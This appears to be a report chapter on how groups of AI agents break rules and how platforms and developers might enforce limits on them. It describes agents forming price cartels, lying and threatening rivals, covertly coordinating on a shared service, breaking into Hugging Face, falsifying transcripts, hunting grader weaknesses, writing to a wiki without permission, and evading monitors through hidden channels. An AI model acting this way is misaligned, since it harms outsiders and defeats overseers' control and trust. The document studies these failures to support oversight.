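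Results from a small group may not hold for a large one. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, the share of proposed code changes that were added to the shared program fell as the groups grew, and it fell steeply for the two older models. Real groups can be much larger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write an operating system.

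A resource should also be scarce in some runs. Johnson (2026) points out in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that agents from different developers typically compete for finite resources such as charging slots and bandwidth. Rules that work when resources are plentiful may fail when they are scarce, as they did in the simulated fishery.

### When agents follow the majority

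A few more violators can also change a group abruptly, because agents copy one another. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) studies this copying in its simplest form. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, with half the group on each. At every step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it all the others' choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

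An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), reports results for groups of 50. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly each model follows the majority. Let *m* be the lead of one option, the number of its supporters minus the number of its opponents, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent chooses that option is then approximately

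*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The parameter β is the majority force. If 30 of 50 agents support an option, *m* is 0.2. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, one with a β of 1 chooses the majority option about 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3 chooses it about 77% of the time. The formula fits all of the ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

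When β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. When it is above 1, one option gains a lead, but the whole group agrees within a reasonable time only if β also exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows while the threshold rises, so each model has a critical group size at which β drops below the threshold. Beyond that size, the expected time to agree grows exponentially.

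| Model | Group size at which consensus breaks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

These models date from 2023 and 2024. The more capable ones generally kept their consensus in larger groups, so the limits for current models are probably higher.

A large group may also follow a clear majority even if it can't create one. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-analyses the experiment and finds that agents in groups of any size recognised a strong majority, such as 75 against 25. Only weak majorities became harder to recognise as the group grew. If most agents on a platform already break a rule, a large group size may therefore not keep newcomers from breaking it too.

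ScienceAlert notes that the experiment had no correct answer and no practical consequences. A rule gives agents a reason to prefer one option, so the follow-up study is closer to what a designer needs. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave agents 100 pairs of real opinions and added each model's own preference, *h*, to the formula:

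*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

When agents strongly tend to follow the majority and only weakly prefer one opinion, the group can get stuck on the opinion its members would not otherwise favour. For one pair of opposing views on gender, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B always settled on the same side when they started evenly split. When 35 of the 50 started on the other side, the group stayed there in some runs and switched to the usual side in others. When 45 started there, the group stayed in virtually every run. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, the model's preference was strong enough to bring the group back from any starting point. Groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT.

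The researchers then added agents that never changed their opinion. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the side it had not favoured, and it stayed there after they left. On the energy question, the group recovered even after 225 stubborn agents joined and left. The 35 agents that tipped the first group made up 41% of the combined 85, although the paper says small numbers of hostile agents are enough to tip a group. The researchers also use "misaligned" to mean contrary to the group's own preference, which need not be harmful.

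A test of rules can borrow both methods. Some runs should start with most agents already breaking the rule, to see whether enforcement can bring the group back into compliance. In others, the tester should plant violators, remove them halfway through and keep measuring violations. If violations continue, removing offenders is not enough, and the platform may need a way to reset the whole group.

### Why 100 copies are not 100 trials

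Agents that share a model can behave alike even without copying one another. The 18 of 30 agents that chose the same name for their branch of the code had all come online at the same time. In several runs of a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects failed in similar ways.

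This similarity makes test results look more certain than they are. Two calculations, both the author's own, show by how much.

Suppose a designer runs a group 90 times, as often as the market experiment ran each regime, and sees no violations. If the true chance of a violation in each run is *p*, the chance of 90 clean runs is (1 − *p*)⁹⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.3%, so at the usual 95% confidence, the upper limit on the violation rate is about one run in 30. A platform that repeated the task 1,000 times a month could have about 33 violations a month. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives roughly the same upper limit, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

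It is tempting to count agents instead. If each run has 100 agents, 90 runs produce 9,000 records of how an agent behaved. But the agents in a run share a model and influence one another. Let ρ be the correlation between the behaviour of any two agents in the same run. For estimating an average, *n* such agents carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With *n* at 100 and ρ at 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about 2. Adding more agents barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 2. The 9,000 records are therefore worth about 180 independent ones.

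Suppose 10% of agents break a rule overall, and the correlation ρ between agents in the same run is 0.5, which is high. Once one agent in a run has broken the rule, any other agent in that run has a 55% chance of breaking it too. A designer can estimate ρ from the test by comparing how often two agents from the same run both break the rule with how often two agents from different runs do.

Large groups are still worth testing because some failures appear only at scale, but the designer should treat each run as little more than one trial. Separate runs provide independent evidence only about the model and prompts tested. Another 90 runs with the same model would mostly repeat whatever tendency led those 18 agents to the same name. To learn how the rules work more generally, the designer has to change the models, instructions and tasks between runs.

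### The same model, alone and in a team

A fourth arm, in which one agent does the whole job alone, would show whether forming a group makes behaviour worse. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 12 tasks where business success conflicted with good behaviour.

In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based the scenarios on conduct for which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a bank's discriminatory lending. Each agent played a manager, specialist or intern, and they worked on the proposal by email. In the other two tasks, a software team built a product. One was a news recommender, which gained views by promoting misinformation. The other was a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment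 cost eight times as much as discharge.

A language model scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, using a rubric that Shen and colleagues adapted from the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude. The ethics score therefore measures how closely agents keep to their developer's rules, not whether they are ethical more broadly. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and counted how much misinformation they recommended or how many sepsis cases they missed. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

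The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | +0.55 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Single agents refused to write some proposals, and those refusals got full marks for ethics. This explains only about 22% of the ethics gap between single agents and teams for Opus 4.1 in the consultancy tasks. The rest of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did what the client had asked. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source also scored the teams lower on ethics, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

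Shen and colleagues trace the gap to how the teams divided the work. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, did not consider them. The other agents ignored the emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer that had itself written a balanced recommender approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Simple review steps did not close the gap, and across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, the way the agents were organised made little difference.

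With Opus 4.5, the newer model, the ethics gap between a team and a single agent nearly closed in two of the three settings, but the team's business advantage almost disappeared as well. A test that measured only ethics would have missed the loss of that advantage, which means the owner may not need a team at all. In the third setting, the news task, both the single agent and the team behaved better, so the gap stayed the same.

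GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5 Mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The results are good evidence that a team can behave worse than its members, but they don't show how often this happens with current models.

### What developers test now

Developers publish most of their safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In August 2026, the only multi-agent evaluations Anderson found in system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests in the Claude Opus 5 card of what agents can do together.

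Vending-Bench Arena, from Andon Labs, is the competitive version of a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to Futurism, each agent in the Arena has its own machine at the same location, which leads to price wars. The Arena also led to collusion, with Claude Opus 4.6 forming a cartel to fix prices.

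Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this kind of conduct, which also included lying and threatening rivals, partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. He adds that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, which seems overstated for price cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception or attempts to gain power, but the model still joined cartels, less than its predecessors did. The model also did much worse at running the business than earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

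Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more partly because it dealt with other agents much more in general.

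The benchmark's main score also relies on few runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the single-agent score averages five runs per model. If a model formed no cartel in five runs, its true rate could still be as high as 45%. These tests also compare models rather than sets of rules, so a designer who wants to compare sets of rules would have to add them to the simulation and run all three arms.

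Anthropic has issued more system cards since Anderson's review. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and the card for Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November with another card.

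The newest models make these tests harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both 5.2 versions voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A group of such agents might follow its rules more closely in a simulation than on the live platform. The designer can check by launching with a small group and few permissions, taking the same four measures on real work, and adding agents only if the results match the simulation.

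## Enforcing limits on groups that nobody set up

A spontaneous group forms when agents that were working separately notice one another, so nobody can test it beforehand. The people responsible for the agents may not find out for weeks. Two such groups became known in the summer of 2026. Both seem to have consisted entirely of agents run by one developer, OpenAI, so they were simpler than groups that could form among agents with many owners.

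### A message board and a forgotten wiki

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a security test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, over 50 agents had joined in, sending more than a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

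The agents were mainly looking for clues about the program that would grade them. They believed it would reject any answer they had obtained in an unintended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader did not check how they had obtained their answers, and the attack did not raise their scores.

Impossible tasks played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. This might prevent some groups from forming, since an agent that can safely give up has less reason to look for help.

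The other group communicated in public. Collusion Wiki, a website by independent researchers, documents about 18,000 posts by agents that had to look up facts under time pressure. The agents could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. They found a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade, and in late May they began posting useful links there. From 16 June they coordinated openly, making about 13,000 edits in a week. Many had questions that other agents had already answered, so sharing answers could save time.

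The posts almost stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's network addresses began reading them. Clark reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident".

Both groups fail the shared-interest bound, even though all the agents apparently worked for the same principal. Hugging Face, an outsider, suffered a break-in. The wiki's administrator had to delete pages that strangers' software had written. OpenAI was harmed too, because a test of what one agent can do is worth little if the agents pool their answers.

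### Did training for teamwork contribute?

OpenAI trains its leading models to work in teams. A model can start a few helper agents, give them parts of its task and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that this habit carried over to agents that had separate tasks and no such tool. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself. Other agents found the note, realised that other agents were using the system and began to trade information there, a behaviour that training then reinforced.

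OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning in one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level as training went on, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply.

That pattern is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but doesn't establish it. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without the team training, and agents that score better by sharing answers might have learned to share them anyway. Anderson says this behavior would be less worrying as a side effect of team training than as a general strategy that agents learn whenever training rewards results. He adds that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and that knowing whether Anthropic trains its models in a similar way would help settle the cause.

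The agents' willingness to follow one another did damage, whatever its origin. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on.

Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. However, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way quickly joined the attack. That figure probably overstates how readily an ordinary agent would join, because most agents in the test never found the board, and those that did had often been looking for a way to cheat.

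### What these groups lack

Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A group that nobody set up usually also lacks several other things that earlier sections assumed.

A group that nobody set up has no member list. The wiki researchers counted over 3,700 names, but the agents had chosen the names themselves, so the number of agents could be higher or lower. Without a list, nobody can count votes, divide a spending cap among the members or tell whether a removed agent has really gone.

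It also has no agreed constitution, although agents may improvise parts of one. On the message board they used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to protect shared equipment. When one agent asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data, they did. Another agent proposed writing to the owner of a dataset, invited vetoes, and received one. But no rule said who could give such orders or which took priority when they conflicted, and one agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. The rules that worked mostly made the group better at carrying out the attack.

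A spontaneous group rarely has an authority that can punish its members. One agent became the main coordinator on the board and sent about 10% of all assignments when it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. But the coordinator had no formal power to punish an agent that refused.

OpenAI had power over the agents because it ran the machines. Its responders disabled 311 storage areas that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack. If the agents had belonged to 50 companies, each company could have stopped only its own agents.

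Ordinary sanctions might not have deterred these agents anyway. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but teach the others something. Recruiters among the agents looked for members with little budget left, and pressed at least one to take part by arguing that its score was already lost. The deterrence condition assumes that an agent has something to lose, but a lower score does little to deter an agent that has given up on its own task or cares more about the group's success.

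The group has no shared log that everyone can trust. The message board recorded what agents told one another but not why they acted. Wijk and colleagues could study the agents' motives only because OpenAI gave them over a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but an auditor would need to know which record the agents could not alter.

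The people who studied the wiki had even less evidence. They could not see any of the agents' reasoning, and they could not recover some of the deleted pages because the site keeps only edits of more than 64 characters.

Finally, the agents have no lasting identities. On the wiki they signed with names such as "OAIResearchMar26", which included a date that the test had apparently assigned at random. An agent can use several names or share an account with other agents, as instances of Mythos 5 did on GitHub.

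### A new name cancels the penalty

Without lasting identities, even a well-designed sanction can fail. Under the escalating reputation formula described earlier, one false report cuts a new agent's reputation from 2/3 to 1/3, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to restore it. Registering again under another name restores it immediately. The agent will choose a new name whenever registering is less burdensome than making six confirmed reports.

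A platform could give newcomers less credit. The table applies the same formula with lower starting values.

| Starting reputation | After one false report | After registering again | Confirmed reports a newcomer needs to reach 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only a starting value of zero removes the benefit of a new name, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A new agent's report would carry no weight, and the agent would have to support six successful reports by established agents before its report alone could trigger a check. On a platform where most agents exist for an hour, hardly any would get that far.

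Other sanctions have the same weakness. A suspended agent can return under a new name, and a fined agent can abandon the account that owes the money. The owner may not intend this, because starting a fresh copy for each task is a normal way to run agents. Only the model and the principal last from one task to the next, so a lasting penalty has to attach to one of them.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

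Some groups settle their differences without any of these arrangements. Anthropic tested such groups in a controlled experiment. In each episode, three agents had orders to convert the same codebase to different languages, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic followed each episode for four hours and recorded how the conflict ended.

It counted an episode as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to take any further part, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the dispute.

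98% of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while the two older models left dozens of conflicts unresolved.

In many of the episodes that ended well, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. They left apologies in the project's files, removed the hostile programs they had written, explained the problem and asked a person to step in.

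The 98% figure covers only how episodes ended, not how the agents behaved before then. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and made peace. Anthropic notes that models in this class often lock other agents out before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. On a live system, a ten-minute lockout may be long enough to do harm.

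The agents were also copies of one model, which probably helped each one guess the others' goals. The results are therefore weak evidence of how three agents from different developers would behave. The experiment also tested only conflict. The agents on OpenAI's message board sometimes clashed, but they did the most harm when they cooperated, and a model that is good at reaching a truce may be just as good at colluding.

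### Rules that travel with the model

When agents meet somewhere that nobody governs, the only rules sure to apply are the ones each agent already has. A developer can train such rules into its models so that they apply on any website and in any group.

Two large developers have written rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to treat instructions from agents that are not its principals as information, not orders, and not to join other AIs, even copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, by default gives no authority to instructions in quoted text or tool output. A post on a message board reaches an agent as tool output, so under this rule "GO" did not authorise any agent to act.

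The incident shows that models can act very differently from what a written rule requires. OpenAI concedes that its agents "are not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with" and is building exercises to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. It is harder to say whether trained rules failed, because a research model that OpenAI never meant to release led the attack, and Anderson notes that nobody outside the company knew how much safety training the models had received.

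Instructions and surrounding software also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Unlike training, those safeguards are not part of the model itself, so a company that builds its own software around the same model may leave them out.

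A developer also can't simply train its agents to trust other agents less, although more suspicion would have helped the Sonnet models in one of Anthropic's experiments. An agent had to make decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

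In the other experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better one were scattered among individual members. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. These agents needed to give more weight to a lone member with new information. Anthropic points out that making agents more or less trusting in general would fix one failure and worsen the other.

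The final weakness is that a developer can train only its own models. If 95 agents in a group come from careful developers and five run on a model that someone has altered to ignore its rules, the five can start a message board. Whether the other 95 join depends on how well their training has taught them to resist persuasion by other agents. Training is still useful, because a board that 95% of agents ignore does less harm than one that nearly all of them join.

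### Conditions of entry

Platforms and tool providers can set their own conditions. A website can require an account to write to it, limit how much newcomers may post, or refuse agents altogether. A company that supplies tools to agents can hide each agent's files from the others. Many of these are hard limits, so they work regardless of an agent's training and values.

Anyone could edit the German wiki. If it had accepted only 50 edits a day until its administrator approved more, the agents could have made at most 350 in the busiest week instead of about 13,000. Before the agents came, the site had needed only two edits a year, so its human users would never have noticed the limit.

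But the agents could also have spread the same 13,000 edits over 38 such sites. They seem to have had many sites to try. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had traced unauthorised activity, apparently by OpenAI's agents, to 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who keep finding others. If each site has a 99% chance of keeping agents out, and the sites' defences fail independently, agents that try 100 sites have a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

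The sites that agents can enter most easily are likely to be sites that nobody maintains. The owner of a 25-year-old wiki gains little from installing controls against agents, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Conditions of entry therefore work better when they are enforced by operators that many agents have to go through, such as the company that runs the agents' machines or the service that fetches web pages for them. There are far fewer of these operators than websites, and they can see traffic from many agents at once.

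Those shared points then become attractive targets. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. OpenAI has since restricted what such services can reach and placed independent controls at two layers, so that a failure in one doesn't let agents escape. A small company that runs agents on rented machines may not be able to do the same.

### Identities, deposits and shared records

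Agents can't evade limits by changing their names if a platform can link each one to someone whose identity stays the same. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems, outside the agents themselves, to attribute actions to particular agents, their users or others; to shape how agents interact; and to detect and remedy harmful actions. The paper compares these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check that it has reached the right website. Tying an agent's actions to a person or legal entity can make others more willing to deal with it, and discourages misuse.

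In the wiki case, a record for each principal would have replaced more than 3,700 names with one. A single suspension could then have covered every agent the principal ran, including any it started later. The same record would let a platform count votes and spending by principal, which earlier sections recommended for other reasons.

A deposit gives the platform something to take from a principal it cannot otherwise reach. The deterrence condition sets the deposit's minimum size. In the earlier price-fixing example, where the detector needed five rounds of data, the sanction had to cost each firm at least 2,000. If the agent can disappear, the platform can collect only what it already holds, so each firm's deposit must also be at least 2,000.

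Charging that for every agent becomes expensive. If a firm starts 1,000 short-lived agents a day, and the platform keeps each deposit for 30 days in case evidence turns up late, the firm will have 60 million held in deposits at any time. One deposit for the whole firm would be cheaper, but it would have to cover whatever all the firm's agents could gain together before anyone noticed. The platform would have to estimate that sum without knowing what the agents might find ways to do.

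A more basic problem with identity checks is that agents can act under somebody else's name. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used accounts belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. A platform that punished the account holders or kept their deposits would have punished victims. An identity system therefore has to establish who is using a credential now, not only who first received it.

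*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, warns that agents could attack or capture the systems that verify them, though it says nobody has yet observed this at scale. On a small scale, OpenAI's agents came close when they gained administrator access to a shared service and created accounts there. Agents with that kind of access to an identity registry could issue themselves valid identities, which everyone who relied on the registry would trust.

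Joining such a scheme is also voluntary when no single party governs the place where agents meet. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes confining agents' dealings to controlled markets with audits, reputation management and oversight. That could work for agents that come to trade. But the agents in the two cases of 2026 met on a file server and an abandoned wiki, where no market operator could have asked them for a deposit.

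A shared record also raises privacy concerns. If every platform can look up everything an agent has done, competitors can learn a good deal about its principal's business. A record that held only proven violations, and let platforms check whether a principal is in good standing, would reveal less. But it would also be less useful for detecting a group early, when no single platform has seen enough to prove a violation.

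### Making principals answer for their agents

Holding principals legally responsible for their agents does not require the agents' cooperation. If a principal has to pay for the harm its agents do, it has a reason to choose careful models, keep logs and stop a run that looks wrong. This applies even if the agents joined a group the principal had never heard of.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and these arguments are easier to make when the group formed spontaneously. For example, the owner of an agent that posted one message could reasonably say they never expected 699 other agents to act on it.

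The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

Neither law was written with groups of agents in mind. Under the directive, a victim can claim the full amount from any one of several companies that are liable for the same damage, and national law decides how those companies share the cost. AB 316 sets no such rule. The choice of rule matters a great deal in a large group. Suppose agents from 100 firms take part in an attack that costs the victim one million dollars. If each firm owes an equal share, it pays 10,000 dollars, which may be too little to change how it runs its agents, and the victim has to find and sue all 100 to recover the full amount. If each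 firm is instead liable for the whole amount, the victim needs to find only one. Every firm then has a strong reason to watch its agents, but a small business could go bankrupt even if its agent only answered a question on a message board. A court could take account of what each agent contributed if someone had kept records.

Records that cross company boundaries barely exist. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) discusses A2A, a protocol that agents can use to pass work to one another. It says that tracing who authorised which action "remains architecturally unsolved" when a chain of agents spans several organisations. It also lists as an open question who is responsible when a chain of ten agents produces a harmful result.

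The Hugging Face break-in was fairly easy to attribute because OpenAI could search its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them and learned that they matched the stolen ones. If OpenAI had not looked, or had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have needed much longer to identify the source.

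The wiki shows what outsiders can do without that help. The researchers inferred that the agents belonged to OpenAI from the names they used, from visits by OpenAI's page-fetching tool, and from the fact that 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. No single piece of evidence was proof, since agents can choose any name and many companies rent the same cloud, but together they made a strong case, and OpenAI's acknowledgement confirmed it.

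That acknowledgement came after the researchers had published. OpenAI staff had apparently been reading the wiki in June, but according to Collusion Wiki, the reports that OpenAI and METR published in August did not explicitly mention the wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether the case proved the need for mandatory requirements. OpenAI says it is working on a framework for when and how to share such incidents. A duty to report would make the other remedies work better, because a platform can't sanction a principal and a victim can't sue one until somebody reveals whose agents were involved.

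### Close the channels or watch them?

Developers and researchers disagree about whether agents should be able to talk to one another at all. The obvious response to both cases is to close the channels, since neither group would have formed if the agents had been unable to reach a shared service or write to a website. Isolation is also necessary whenever a developer wants to know what an agent can do on its own.

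The Google DeepMind researchers who saw cheating spread among agents writing mathematical proofs argue against taking away agents' legitimate communication channels. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they write that doing so "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". They would instead give agents channels that are attractive, structured and open to inspection. In their experiment, the agents that objected to the cheating found it because the proofs were in a shared library, and they warned others over the same channels through which it had spread.

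Events at OpenAI give this argument some support. Agents began using the shared service as a message board in May. In early July, after heavy agent traffic caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. By 8 July the agents had made a new one. Each closure may also favour the groups hardest to find, and agents that keep losing channels might eventually learn to hide messages inside ordinary text.

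But this was a poor test of whether closing channels works. In late May, an internal team had noticed messages between agents, but the people who rebuilt the service in July did not realize that agents were using it to talk to one another. They cleared the messages by accident and left agents able to send more. The group ended when OpenAI later stopped the runs and shut down the model. Posting on the wiki also almost stopped within a day of the first staff visits.

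The DeepMind study has no comparison group either. All its agents had open channels, so it can't show that agents without them would have built secret channels or cheated more. Its evidence on open channels is mixed. The Next Web reports that most of the agents never noticed the cheating, and that nobody read the complaints until the run was over. Without a shared library, the agent that found the flaw might have been the only one to use it.

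Giving agents an official channel doesn't stop them from using others. Agents in Anthropic's pricing game colluded through a private channel when they had one and through the public listings when they did not. A group that wants to hide something can discuss harmless matters on the channel people monitor and discuss everything else elsewhere.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, and its agents learned to improvise channels because training had taught them that teamwork is rewarded, then providing official channels during training may have helped cause the problem that DeepMind's proposal is meant to solve. OpenAI holds that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, but it is adding stricter isolation for risky work, more monitoring, and training for multi-agent settings.

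Software has to do most of the monitoring, because agents can write faster than people can read. Seventy thousand messages and files in five days is about ten a minute, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 190 hours to read them. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. Normally, only the company that runs a model can see its reasoning, so in a group with many owners, a platform could monitor only the messages.

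Anderson warns that agents may learn to coordinate in ways a monitor cannot read if they earn more reward by coordinating than by obeying, and training penalises only the coordination that the monitor catches. A developer can reduce this risk by using what the monitor finds to stop runs and repair the task, without training the model directly against the monitor. Anderson thinks the pressure to evade the monitor might arise even then.

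The choice therefore depends on why the agents are running. Someone who needs independent answers should isolate the agents, watch for signs that the isolation has failed, and stop the run if it has. A marketplace can't isolate its agents, because they come to deal with one another and can usually find another place to talk. It loses little by giving them a channel it can read, as long as software can hold back a suspicious message or result until a person reviews it.
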